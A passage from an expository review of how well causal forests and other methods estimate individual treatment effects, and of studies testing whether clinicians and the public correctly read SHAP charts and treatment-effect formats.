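Effect estimates can fail a similar test. Brooks, Chapman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the properties of patient-specific treatment effect estimates from causal forest algorithms*, simulated eleven populations of 50,000 patients with a disease that a treatment can cure. Six yes-or-no characteristics determine how much the treatment raises a patient's chance of cure. Each one that a patient has adds 2.4 to 14.3 percentage points, so the true benefit ranges from 0 to 50 points and averages 25.

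The populations differ only in how much doctors know about who benefits. At one extreme, doctors assume that everyone gains 25 points, and who gets treated depends on factors unrelated to benefit. At the other, doctors know each patient's true benefit and tend to treat those who would benefit most. About half the patients in every population receive treatment.

The researchers then ran a causal forest on the records with only four of the six characteristics, leaving out the two that mattered most.

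| What doctors know about each patient's benefit | True average benefit, treated | True average benefit, untreated | Error of the forest, treated | Error of the forest, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0 points | 25.1 points | −1% | −1% |
| Half | 30.1 points | 20.0 points | 0% | +37% |
| Everything | 32.9 points | 17.2 points | −1% | +76% |

When doctors chose well whom to treat, the forest's estimates were accurate on average for treated patients but much too high for the rest. In the last row, untreated patients would have gained 17 points from treatment, but the forest estimated about 30.

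A smaller invented example shows why. Two hundred patients with broken shoulders look identical in the records, and each has a 10% chance of full recovery without surgery. Surgery would raise that chance by 35 percentage points for half of them and by 5 for the other half, and surgeons can tell the two groups apart by looking at the fracture. They operate only on the first group, so 45% of the operated patients recover fully, compared with 10% of the others. The 35-point difference in the records is the true effect for the patients who had surgery. But software would also report 35 points for the next patient with the same record, even if she would gain only 5.

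In both the simulation and the shoulder example, treated and untreated patients would have done equally well without treatment, so the usual worry about hidden confounders, that treated patients were sicker to begin with, does not apply. Economists call this situation essential heterogeneity, or sorting on the gain, and have long known that it affects ordinary regression. Brooks and colleagues show that it also affects causal forests. They think it is likely in practice and give the real example of surgery for shoulder fractures, where the complexity of the fracture and the patient's resilience both influence the decision to operate but are missing from American insurance records.

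Recording all six characteristics reduced the error but did not eliminate it. When doctors knew everything, the estimates were still 15% too low for treated patients and 31% too high for untreated ones. In that case, almost a third of the patients were nearly certain to receive the treatment or nearly certain not to, and Brooks and colleagues attribute much of the error to this lack of overlap between treated and untreated patients.

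The 76% depends on the numbers the researchers chose, and they tested only one kind of causal forest. The direction of the error applies more generally and is inconvenient for clinicians, who need an estimate most when they are unsure whether to treat. Brooks and colleagues advise researchers to write down why doctors choose the treatment before estimating anything, and to state that the estimates best fit patients whom doctors are already likely to treat.

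### What a check by groups can show

Random assignment removes this problem because doctors no longer choose who is treated. Trial data allow a fairer check of effect estimates, though only for groups of patients. Researchers take trial patients whose data they did not use to build the model, rank them by predicted benefit and divide them into groups, often thirds. Within each group, they compare the outcomes of treated and untreated patients.

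Suppose a model predicts that a drug lowers risk by 12 points in the top third of patients and by 2 points in the bottom third. If the trial shows reductions of 11 and 3 points, the model correctly predicted which group benefits more and roughly how much each group benefits. If the trial shows a reduction of 7 points in both groups, the model predicted a difference that does not exist, even if its average prediction was also 7 points.

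A match between predicted and observed effects in a group cannot confirm the estimate for one patient. In the top third, a fall in risk from 40% to 28% matches the predicted 12 points. The average would be the same if the drug lowered risk by 24 points in half of these patients and did nothing for the other half, because of an unrecorded characteristic. Every individual estimate would then be wrong by 12 points. Smaller groups don't solve this because they have wider confidence intervals, and a group of one patient has only one outcome, with the drug or without it.

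Researchers also use a measure called the c-for-benefit. They pair each treated patient with an untreated patient who has the same predicted treatment effect. A pair shows apparent benefit if only the untreated patient has the bad outcome, apparent harm if only the treated patient does, and no difference if both have the same result. The c-for-benefit is the probability that, of two pairs with different results, the model predicted more benefit for the pair that showed more. Random guessing scores 0.5. Even a good model usually scores well below 1, because much of what happens in any pair is due to chance.

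### Corticosteroids for IgA nephropathy

In IgA nephropathy, an immune protein builds up in the kidneys and inflames them. Trials of corticosteroids, which suppress inflammation, have given conflicting results, and the side effects can be life-threatening. A model that could identify the patients who benefit would therefore be useful.

Hölscher, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy*, used the records and biopsies of 1,022 patients in eight cohorts, 464 to develop a model and 558 to validate it. The patients were treated outside trials, so their own doctors had decided who received steroids. The model's features included kidney function, protein in the urine, pathologists' scores and five measurements that software made from biopsy images.

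The researchers used an X-learner, which, like a T-learner, starts with separate outcome models for treated and untreated patients. It then compares each patient's actual outcome with the prediction of the model for the other group. Two further models learn how these differences depend on the features, and the propensity score sets the weight given to each model. The outcome was the time, up to five years, until a patient lost half of her kidney function or reached kidney failure.

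On average, steroids made no significant difference. In the third of validation patients with the highest predicted benefit, they added 0.43 years without progression (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.73), or about five months. The other two thirds gained essentially nothing (−0.005 years, interval −0.3 to 0.22). The c-for-benefit was 0.60 (0.53 to 0.67). Hölscher and colleagues estimate that treating only the top third would have reduced steroid use in the validation cohort by 60.7%.

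These results are encouraging, but only 112 people in the validation cohort took steroids, and only 49 had the outcome. The gain in the top third was 0.63 years in the development data and about a third smaller in new patients. The model also overestimated the benefit for the lowest third, which could lead to unnecessary treatment.

A larger problem is that the group check, like the model, used observational data. Hölscher and colleagues adjusted for the recorded features with the doubly robust correction. If doctors in all eight cohorts gave steroids partly because of something unrecorded, the model and the check would share the same error and could agree despite being wrong. The researchers calculated that a hidden confounder would need to multiply both the chance of treatment and the risk of the outcome by about 1.8 to explain away the difference between the top and bottom thirds. Protein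 in the urine, a leading reason for treatment, raised the chance of steroids by a factor of only 1.2. This makes a single strong confounder less likely, but several weaker ones could act together. Hölscher and colleagues call for validation in randomised trials. *Comparison of causal forest and regression-based approaches to evaluate treatment effect heterogeneity*, a 2023 study of diabetes drugs, has the same limitation because its validation data were also observational.

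The kidney study also has a good example of a use of SHAP that Carriero and colleagues accept. In the chart of the effect model, wider spaces between the kidney's tubules, usually a sign of scarring, went with less benefit from steroids. Unexpectedly, patients with very wide spaces seemed to benefit. A pathologist who did not know the predictions examined 60 biopsies with wide spaces, half from patients with high predicted benefit and half from patients with low predicted benefit. Inflammation between the tubules was four times as common in the high-benefit half, which makes sense because steroids treat inflammation. The researchers used the chart only to decide what to examine, and the finding itself came from the biopsies. They regard it as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

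### Cooling after cardiac arrest

Some doctors cool unconscious patients to 33 °C after a cardiac arrest to protect the brain. Two large trials, TTM and TTM2, found no clear benefit over keeping the patient's temperature close to normal. Cooling could still have helped patients with more severe brain injury and harmed others, so that the effects cancelled out.

In *Differentiated effect of hypothermia versus normothermia after cardiac arrest by neurological status*, Lileikyte, Marinho and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences among the 2,789 patients in the two trials. Within six months, 49.4% of the cooled patients and 47.9% of the others had died. The researchers estimated the effect of cooling on each patient from eleven features known on arrival at hospital, such as the time until the heart restarted and whether the pupils reacted to light. They used a causal forest and Bayesian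 additive regression trees (BART), which combine many small trees and give a range of plausible effects for each patient.

In the combined data, the causal forest's estimates ranged from a 1.2-point reduction in the risk of death with cooling to a 2.1-point increase. BART's estimates ranged from a 0.5-point reduction to a 1.5-point increase, and the probability that cooling would help a given patient was always between 42% and 53%. There was no statistical evidence that the effect varied between patients (p = 0.99). Separate analyses of each trial gave consistent results.

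A range this narrow gives doctors no reason to choose a patient's temperature based on these eleven features. It also conflicts with earlier observational studies that suggested a benefit for some patients, but in those studies doctors or hospitals had chosen the temperature.

The effect could still differ by a few points between patients. If the 2,789 patients were split in half by predicted benefit, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in effect between the halves would extend about 7 points in each direction. Lileikyte and colleagues also note that sedatives can distort early neurological examinations and that only 1,462 patients had complete records. TTM kept its comparison group at 36 °C, while TTM2 treated its comparison group only for fever.

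A wide range of estimates does not prove that a treatment's effect differs between people. *Causal Forests in Practice* analysed a randomised trial of a healthy food subsidy in Canada and found estimates that varied visibly between participants. The researchers then tested whether participants with larger predicted effects had larger actual effects. The test gives a coefficient of 1 if the forest's predicted differences are the right size and 0 if they are noise. The coefficient was 0.44, too uncertain to distinguish from zero (p = 0.27), and the difference in effect between participants with high and low predicted effects was not significant either. A clinical screen that showed each person's estimate would have displayed these differences even though the tests did not confirm them.

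### Seventeen methods and two aspirin trials

The hardest test is to build a model on one trial and check it on another. *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on two trials of aspirin given soon after a stroke. The International Stroke Trial enrolled 19,435 patients at 467 hospitals, and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial enrolled 21,106 at 413 hospitals. Both trials found a small average benefit, about 13 fewer people dead or dependent on others for every 1,000 treated.

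The researchers tried 17 methods, including T-learners, S-learners, X-learners and causal forests. They first built the models on two thirds of the patients in each trial and tested them on the other third. The table shows the results for five of the methods in the international trial, where the outcome was death or dependency at six months.

| Method | C-for-benefit, training patients | C-for-benefit, test patients | Fit to group effects, test patients |
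|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner with random forests | 0.97 | 0.49 | −5.86 |
| S-learner with XGBoost | 0.68 | 0.49 | −3.07 |
| Causal forest | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| T-learner with logistic regression | 0.54 | 0.50 | −1.70 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.01 |

The last column compares the predicted and observed effects in groups of patients with similar predicted benefit. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than giving everyone the average effect, and a negative score is worse than that. The T-learner with random forests seemed almost perfect in the patients it was trained on but did no better than chance in the test patients. An X-learner with BART scored 0.43 in the last column, but its c-for-benefit in test patients was only 0.52, and one good score among 17 methods may be luck.

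Every method's estimates also failed when the researchers tested each model on the other trial. For this comparison they used 16 features that both trials had recorded, with death within two or four weeks as the outcome. Differences between Chinese and other patients cannot be the main reason for the failures, because the estimates had already failed in patients from the same trial.

The same models were good at predicting who would die or become dependent. These trials therefore show that accurate outcome predictions do not guarantee accurate effect estimates, although Chen and colleagues note that researchers sometimes cite such predictions as support for effect estimates.

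The models may have failed because aspirin helps most stroke patients about equally, leaving no differences to find, or because the benefit depends on characteristics that the trials did not record. In simulations by the same team, logistic regression recovered the true effects when they depended on the features in the way the model assumed, while the causal forest and the T-learner with random forests did poorly. When the effect hardly depended on the features, the methods failed to capture individual effects. The trial data are not enough to determine which explanation is right for aspirin, though Chen and colleagues mention some evidence that the drug works differently in men and women.

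These results strengthen the case for the multiplication method, which multiplies each patient's risk by the same relative effect. It cannot detect patients who respond unusually well or badly, but 17 methods designed to detect them could not do so reliably either in trials of about 20,000 patients each.

Acting on the individual estimates could do harm. Most of the models predicted that aspirin would hurt some patients, and a doctor who trusted the models would withhold it from those patients. If aspirin helps everyone equally, about 13 more people would be dead or dependent for every 1,000 who went without it.

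## Whether people understand SHAP explanations when tested

Researchers showed medical students and members of the public SHAP charts of cancer risk. Most could pick out the most important feature, but neither group did reliably better than random guessing when asked what the numbers on the chart meant.

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues tested whether people understand SHAP explanations of QCancer, a regression model that estimates a patient's cancer risk from symptoms, age and habits. In an earlier experiment, showing general practitioners a chart of QCancer's feature weights had not made them more willing to follow its advice, and the researchers suspected that the doctors had trouble understanding the chart.

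### Joyce Acorn's risk, explained in two ways

The researchers wrote vignettes about fictitious patients. One describes Joyce Acorn, a 65-year-old who smokes 20 cigarettes a day. She has had indigestion for a month, has increasing difficulty swallowing and has lost her appetite. QCancer estimates her risk of stomach or gullet cancer at 31.90%.

The participants saw SHAP explanations and a simpler kind called Occlusion-1. Both compare Joyce with a healthy 40-year-old woman who does not smoke and has a body mass index of 25. For Occlusion-1, the software sets one feature to this woman's value, leaves the others alone, runs the model again and subtracts:

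Occlusion-1 value = prediction for the patient − prediction with one feature at its baseline value

A feature's Occlusion-1 value is how much the model's predicted risk changes when that feature is moved to the baseline. The last column of the table subtracts each of Joyce's Occlusion-1 values from her 31.9% risk.

| Joyce's feature | Baseline value | Occlusion-1 value (points) | Predicted risk after the change |
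|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | None | +30.8 | 1.1% |
| Age 65 | 40 | +28.7 | 3.2% |
| Indigestion | None | +22.1 | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoking | Non-smoker | +17.7 | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite | None | +11.3 | 20.6% |
| Body mass index 30.6 | 25 | −2.2 | 34.1% |

The six values add up to about 108 percentage points, more than three times Joyce's whole risk. Her SHAP values, by contrast, must add up to the difference between her risk and the healthy woman's, which is at most 31.9 points.

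The total is so high because Joyce's features interact, as high blood pressure and insulin did in the earlier two-feature model. Her difficulty swallowing raises the score so much because she is 65, smokes and has other symptoms, and taking away any one of these removes a large part of the risk. Occlusion-1 therefore counts the shared part of the risk several times, whereas SHAP divides it among the features. Both methods chose the same six features for Joyce and ranked difficulty swallowing first, but their numbers were very different.

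Occlusion-1 directly shows how the score would move if an input changed. It does not show Joyce how to lower her risk, although its wording could suggest that it does. In the text version, difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%". Difficulty swallowing is a symptom of the cancer, not a cause, so relieving it would not remove the tumour. The percentage sign can also mislead, because the figure is in percentage points.

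### Finding the longest bar and knowing what it means

The final samples contained 94 members of the public, recruited online, and 69 medical students with an average age of 22. Almost none had used a medical AI tool before. Each person read four vignettes, two with one kind of explanation and two with another. Each pair included one low-risk patient, below NICE's 3% referral threshold, and one high-risk patient, above it.

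The explanations were SHAP charts, Occlusion-1 charts and Occlusion-1 text. Each showed six features and came with a short description of how to read it. In the Occlusion-1 description, a feature's percentage was the change in predicted risk if that feature moved to its baseline value, while in the SHAP description it was "an indicative importance only aggregated over various combinations of values for other features".

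After each vignette, participants had to name the most important feature according to the explanation. In the public sample, 72% were right at least three times out of four, as were 86% of the students. The researchers excluded five people who were wrong every time.

Participants then turned to a new page, which tested objective comprehension. It asked, "What would you say best describes a feature's percentage" in the explanation on the previous page, and offered four descriptions. One was correct for SHAP and another for Occlusion-1, so someone guessing at random would be right 25% of the time. The paper reports the results as odds, which convert to these approximate shares of correct answers, with confidence intervals in brackets:

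| Explanation | General public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 32% (19–43%) | 24% (11–47%) |
| Occlusion-1 | 24% (9–38%) | 39% (28–52%) |

Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably above 25%. The difference between the two methods was not significant in either sample (p = 0.57 for the public and 0.36 for the students), although the researchers had expected people to understand Occlusion-1 better because it is simpler.

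The low scores are worrying because the participants had read the correct description only a page earlier. But the SHAP description is hard to follow and doesn't explain that the numbers add up to the difference between two predictions. A clearer sentence might have produced better scores. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been too hard to reveal a difference between the methods. They add that the options were simple, so the results still cast doubt on how well people understand feature attributions in general.

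Recognising a definition is also only one part of reading a chart. A doctor who picks the wrong description could still notice that a patient is wrongly recorded as a smoker. None of the four-option questions covered causes, so a doctor could answer them correctly and still believe that insulin damages the kidneys.

### Why text felt clearer than a chart

Participants also rated, from 0 to 10, how well they thought they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it. The table gives the average ratings.

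| Explanation | Felt comprehension, public | Felt comprehension, students | Trust, public | Trust, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 | 4.82 | About 5.4 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 | 5.06 | 6.03 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 | 5.41 | 5.66 |

The paper lists the students' trust in SHAP charts as 6.73, but this must be a mistake, because it also reports that both samples trusted SHAP charts least. Its regression results imply a value of 5.4.

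With the two Occlusion-1 formats (text and chart) combined, participants in both samples felt they understood Occlusion-1 better than SHAP, by about half a point, and trusted it more. Separate comparisons of the formats suggest that much of the advantage in felt comprehension came from the text. Both samples rated the text significantly clearer than the SHAP charts, by 0.80 points among the public and 0.67 among the students. The Occlusion-1 charts had no significant advantage over the SHAP charts in either sample. The public also found the text clearer than an Occlusion-1 chart (p = 0.03), although both present the same kind of number.

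The results for trust were less consistent. The public trusted the text significantly more than the SHAP charts, while the students trusted the Occlusion-1 charts significantly more than the SHAP charts.

A developer who wants patients to feel that they understand a risk score should therefore try writing the explanation in sentences before switching to another method. The evidence for this is weaker for clinicians, because the students rated the Occlusion-1 text and charts about equally clear. The researchers did not test a text version of SHAP because they could not find wording that was both faithful to SHAP and easy to understand, so it is unknown whether sentences would help there.

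Members of the public rated Occlusion-1 text the clearest, but only about 24% of their answers correctly identified what an Occlusion-1 number meant. The researchers combined text and charts in that test, so the results do not show whether text improved people's actual understanding. If text only makes readers more confident, a hospital that chooses it because staff like it could see the same mistakes, with staff less likely to question them.

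Rago and colleagues tested medical students and leave open whether the results apply to experienced staff. An experienced doctor would know far better than a student how seriously to take difficulty swallowing. But the doctor couldn't tell from that knowledge how the software calculated the bar, and it could make a wrong interpretation easier to believe.

### Confident answers that the chart cannot support

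A reader can understand everything on a chart and still draw conclusions it does not support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) measured understanding and unsupported conclusions separately. They recruited 200 adults in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants were not clinicians, and the study did not include SHAP.

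The setting was a home health system that tells people whether they are at high or low risk of a chronic disease. It used seven features, including glucose, insulin and body mass index. Half the participants saw explanations of a logistic regression, and half saw explanations of a decision tree. Each person saw four kinds:

- *Model structure*: the full equation with its coefficients, or the full tree.
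- *Decision surface*: a map of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary and the others stay fixed.
- *Counterfactual*: the smallest change to a person's features that would change the prediction.
- *Feature importance*: a bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature across all patients.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the answer to one of them. The other was about something related that the explanation didn't show, so the correct answer was "cannot infer". For example, participants could tell from the bar chart that glucose was the most important feature. They couldn't tell whether raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars showed how much each feature mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

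| Explanation | Correct about what it stated | Correct about what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | About 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model structure | 50% | About 27% |

The three approximate figures follow from the paper's regression results. Choosing at random among the three answers would give the right one 33% of the time. Participants did much worse than that on feature importance, so most of them had filled in the missing information themselves rather than just being unsure about it.

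Participants most often over-interpreted the two explanations they understood best, which were also the two they rated easiest to understand. For feature importance and model structure, people who read too much into the explanation were significantly more confident in their answer than people who recognised its limits. The least confident quarter of participants chose "cannot infer" only slightly more often than average (1.95 times in eight questions, compared with 1.88), which suggests that unsure participants were not simply choosing it as a safe option.

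Unlike the importance chart, a SHAP waterfall plot covers one patient and shows whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. But it does not show how the score would respond if a feature changed, or whether the feature causes the disease, and a reader could assume answers to both just as confidently. Xuan and colleagues cite research by Chromik and colleagues on explanations closer to SHAP, which divide a single prediction among its features. People in that research also overestimated how much they had understood.

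These findings support the idea behind explanation cards, that whoever supplies an explanation should state what readers cannot conclude from it. Günther and colleagues argue that users should not have to work this out themselves. Their example card for a refused loan tells the applicant how much to save, then warns that changing jobs or having more or fewer dependants could alter the decision. However, the participants in both experiments had read a description beside each explanation and still made mistakes. One description even stated that the importance chart showed how important each feature was "overall". A warning against a specific wrong conclusion might work better than a general description, but researchers need to test this.

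### Whether technical training would be enough

Data-science training alone may not be enough for clinicians to interpret SHAP explanations correctly. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, participants with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics were slightly better at understanding what the explanations showed, averaging 2.74 correct answers out of four compared with 2.46 for other participants. They were not significantly better at recognising what the explanations left open. General education helped with both, but people who understood what an explanation showed could still read too much into it.

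Professional experience with risk scores may not be enough either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases included real financial transactions and public data on credit, income and maternal health. For each case, participants saw a model's score and decided whether there was a risk. Some cases had no explanation, while the others had short written reasons and a bar chart based on one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in unrevealed features.

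None of the eight versions made participants' decisions more accurate than no explanation did, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. This can lead to over-reliance, because a more confident analyst has less reason to check a wrong score. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, so they had little commercial reason to look for this result.

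The experiment measured decisions and did not ask participants what a bar meant, so they may have understood the charts and found that the score already contained all the useful information. The experiment does show that developers cannot rely on automatic measures of explanation quality, because standard measures, such as whether a few features have most of the weight, poorly predicted whether people found a chart clear.

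### What tests of doctors and nurses have measured

Searches of PubMed and preprint servers found no study that tested practising doctors or nurses on what a SHAP plot means, and none that measured how often clinicians mistake feature attributions for causes. Such studies may exist elsewhere, but the closest research found measured something else.

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians from two American health systems. Participants saw five synthetic patients whom a model had flagged as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They compared feature attributions with counterfactuals and rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the risk is high". The attributions came from Integrated Gradients, which, like SHAP, compares the patient with a baseline and gives each input a number.

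Attributions had the strongest positive effects on trust and on understanding of both the model and the explanation itself. But the clinicians rated their own understanding, and no question checked it. The numbers were not easy to interpret. In one example, a score of 4.5 for the patient's oxygen supply meant that this reading had raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average input had. A clinician could see that oxygen mattered most and agree that the chart was understandable without knowing what the 4.5 measured. Also, only 39 of the 62 people who started the survey finished it, so those who found the explanations confusing may have dropped out.

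Brown and colleagues also asked clinicians to list the five features that best indicated that the patient was at high risk, and let them revise the list after each explanation. All three types of explanation led to changes, which shows that clinicians used a chart about the model to revise their view of the patient. This could be helpful if the model relied on a warning sign they had missed, but harmful if it relied on a feature that was only a proxy, like insulin in the kidney model. The lists had no correct answer, so we can't tell from the survey whether the changes were helpful or harmful.

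Studies in this field often measure understanding by self-rating. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* asked participants whether charts were easy to interpret, and *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* collected ratings of how understandable SHAP was. Most of the clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* called SHAP intuitive after a brief explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 33 studies that measured whether clinicians could understand explanations, and 25 of them reported a positive result, typically using ratings, structured tasks or usability questionnaires. One study in the review compared actual comprehension with self-assessment across six kinds of output and found that the two often differed.

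Frequent use of SHAP explanations does not show that people understand them either. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, a study of a tool for planning nurses' shifts, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations after an hour of training. The researchers did not check whether the nurses interpreted the explanations correctly, and they acknowledge this gap in the discussion.

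There are only hints that people misread these explanations as causal. In *An Explainable AI Application (AF'fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients*, researchers showed cardiologists the features behind a risk score for patients treated for an irregular heartbeat. The cardiologists found the features convincing but asked, "Then what should I do?" One suggested using the system to nudge patients to change their behaviour. That could be good advice if the behaviour affects the heart rhythm, and the doctors may have known which behaviours do. But the features behind a risk score cannot show which treatment or change in behaviour would help.

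A direct test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could show doctors Mrs Ellis's waterfall plot, which starts at the hospital's average prediction of 12%, includes +9 points for insulin and ends at 30%. The doctors would then judge three statements as true, false or impossible to tell from the plot:

| Statement | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Her predicted risk is 18 points above the hospital's average prediction. | True |
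| Deleting insulin from her record would lower her score by 9 points. | Impossible to tell |
| Stopping her insulin would lower her risk of kidney disease. | Impossible to tell |

The first statement tests whether doctors can read the baseline, and the second tests whether they confuse a SHAP value with a model change. The third would measure how many mistake an attribution for a cause. Researchers would also need to include some less familiar features, because a doctor could use medical knowledge to reject the statement about insulin without understanding the plot.

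## Whether clinicians read treatment effects correctly

When researchers in eight countries asked doctors and trainees to judge the size of treatment effects, most chose the wrong answer in every format tested. They did so even though clinicians see treatment effects throughout their careers, in trial reports, guidelines and drug advertisements. Because of that exposure, an estimate that a drug lowers a patient's risk by 8 percentage points looks much more familiar to clinicians than a SHAP value.

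### The same effect in different formats

The invented patient's five-year risk of kidney disease is 40% without a blood pressure drug and 32% with it. A screen could show both risks, the difference of 8 points, the relative risk of 0.8, the relative reduction of 20%, or the number of patients doctors must treat to prevent one case, which is 13. The relative figures leave out the patient's own risk, so they would be the same for someone whose risk falls from 1% to 0.8%.

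The eight-country survey took place at teaching sessions in internal and family medicine, where 531 of the 610 people present returned a paper questionnaire that described hypothetical treatments for chronic pain in six formats. Respondents rated each effect as trivial, small but important, moderate or large, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to see either small or large effects.

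| Format | What the number gives | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | Difference between two risks, in percentage points | 40% |
| Relative risk | One risk divided by the other | 35% |
| Ratio of means | One average pain score divided by the other | 33% |
| Standardised mean difference | Difference in average scores, in standard deviations | 30% |
| Mean difference | Difference in average scores, in points on the pain scale | About 19% |
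| Minimal important difference units | Difference in average scores, divided by the smallest difference that matters to patients | About 19% |

An effect estimate for kidney disease is a risk difference. Respondents understood this format best, but 60% still got it wrong. Training did not seem to help. The 44% of respondents with formal training in research methods rated the formats as more useful than the rest did, but did not score significantly better. Usefulness ratings would therefore have been a poor guide to who understood the formats.

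Clinicians may understand treatment effects better than the low scores suggest. Calling an effect "moderate" or "large" is partly a value judgement, so a doctor could understand a number and still disagree with the researchers' label. Respondents did better on small effects than on large ones in five of the six formats, which might mean that the researchers set the threshold for "large" too low. The survey also did not test whether respondents knew that a risk difference of 8 points means eight fewer cases per 100 treated patients. In a commentary on the survey, Bartlett and Gagnon suggest adding a plain-language explanation to the risk difference and using visual displays.

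A later online survey of 762 doctors, psychologists, nurses and other health professionals, half of them in Germany, added a format that shows the risk without treatment beside the risk with it, which is close to what Bartlett and Gagnon advise. Respondents did best with this format, giving 56% correct answers, where guessing among the three options would give 33%. The risk difference came second, and the number needed to treat did worse than both. Respondents did worse with the relative risk than with most formats, but they felt confident about it and tended to mistake small relative effects for larger ones.

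That error can affect prescribing. In many experiments, clinicians saw an effect as larger, and were more willing to recommend the treatment, when they read the relative reduction instead of the absolute one. A hospital may therefore get more prescriptions from the same estimate if it displays "20% lower risk" rather than "32% instead of 40%".

The number needed to treat can also mislead readers when the estimate is uncertain. With 100 treated and 100 untreated patients, the interval for the 8-point reduction ran from a reduction of about 21 points to an increase of about 5. Converting the two ends gives 5 patients treated per case prevented and 20 treated per case caused. The interval includes any benefit up to one case prevented per 5 patients treated, no effect, and any harm up to one case caused per 20, but written as "5 to 20" it looks like a narrow range of benefit. In percentage points,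 a reader can at least see that the interval includes zero.

Statistical significance can also mislead readers about effect size. *Not a panacea*, a study of medical students' misconceptions about p-values, found that many students took statistically significant results to be large and clinically relevant. Adding effect sizes to the abstracts they read was not enough to correct this. The study recommends more consistent reporting of the number needed to treat, but the online survey suggests that reporting the two risks would be better.

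### What clinicians expect a treatment to do for one patient

In *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues gave patient vignettes to 542 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care. For each patient, the clinicians estimated the risk of a bad outcome without treatment and the chance that a common treatment would prevent it. An expert panel set the correct ranges using systematic reviews, trials and risk calculators.

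| Treatment and outcome | Untreated risk, clinicians' median | Untreated risk, evidence | Chance of benefit, clinicians' median | Chance of benefit, evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin for atrial fibrillation, stroke within 1 year | 5% | 0.4–2% | 50% | 0.2–1% |
| Drugs for mild high blood pressure, cardiovascular event within 5 years | 10% | 3–12% | 30% | 0–3.3% |
| Bisphosphonate for osteoporosis, hip fracture within 5 years | 10% | 0.3–1% | 40% | 0.1–0.4% |
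| Statin for mildly raised cholesterol, cardiovascular event within 5 years | 10% | 2–5% | 20% | 0.3–2% |

In each vignette, between 60% and 70% of the clinicians gave a chance of benefit higher than their own estimate of the untreated risk. This is impossible, because a drug cannot prevent more strokes than would happen without it. Trainees made up half the sample, and their estimates did not differ significantly from those of clinicians in practice.

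The most likely explanation is that many clinicians were thinking in relative terms. Warfarin lowers the risk of stroke by 39% to 50%, so "50%" would be a reasonable estimate of the share of strokes it prevents. Some clinicians may have understood the question that way, because "the chance that warfarin will prevent a stroke" can also mean its chance of working in a man who would otherwise have one. But this can't explain all the errors, because 38% to 54% of clinicians, depending on the vignette, gave an answer above the highest relative reduction that the evidence supports.

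Overestimating the untreated risk was a smaller part of the problem. If the clinicians had multiplied their median 5% risk of stroke by a relative reduction of 50%, they would have got 2.5%, not 50%. Software that estimates treatment effects has the advantage of doing this multiplication for them.

Morgan and colleagues also asked a question that wasn't about a particular patient. If 3% of patients will have a bad outcome and a treatment has a relative risk reduction of 33%, how many bad outcomes does it prevent among 100 patients? The correct answer is 1, and the median answer was 2. The researchers take this as a sign that clinicians can do the calculation but don't apply it to familiar treatments. That reading is generous, because at least a quarter of the answers were 20 or more, when only three of the 100 patients would have had a bad outcome without treatment.

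Public officials make the same mistake. Morgan and colleagues recall that during the Covid-19 pandemic, the head of the US Food and Drug Administration said blood plasma from recovered patients would have saved 35 out of 100 people. The 35% was the relative reduction in deaths, and the absolute reduction was 3 percentage points.

Clinicians who expected more benefit also reported treating more of their patients. Those who estimated warfarin's chance of preventing a stroke at close to the correct 1% said they recommended it to about 35% of similar patients, compared with about 60% for those who estimated around 50%. This does not prove that high estimates cause more prescribing, since clinicians who often prescribe a drug may come to expect more benefit from it. Clinicians also reported their own prescribing, which was not checked against records.

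### An average is not a promise

A clinician who reads a 20% relative reduction as 20 percentage points misjudges the size of an effect. Even after reading the size correctly, she can mistake an average effect for a certain benefit to one patient. She might know that the blood pressure drug prevents eight cases of kidney disease per 100 patients and still prescribe it believing that it will protect a particular patient, who is much more likely to be one of those it doesn't help.

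The answers about warfarin may reflect both errors. At least 98 of 100 men like this patient would have no stroke that year even without the drug, yet a quarter of the clinicians put his chance of benefit at 80% or more, apparently expecting it to prevent a stroke in him. Their answers alone are not enough to tell whether they were wrong about warfarin's average effect or had stopped thinking of it as an average. To separate the errors, researchers would need to ask clinicians how many of 100 similar patients the drug helps, and then whether the estimate means that this patient will be one of them.

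A narrow confidence interval could make the second error more tempting. If the interval for the 8-point reduction runs from 7 to 9 points, a clinician could easily think every patient's reduction is between 7 and 9 points.

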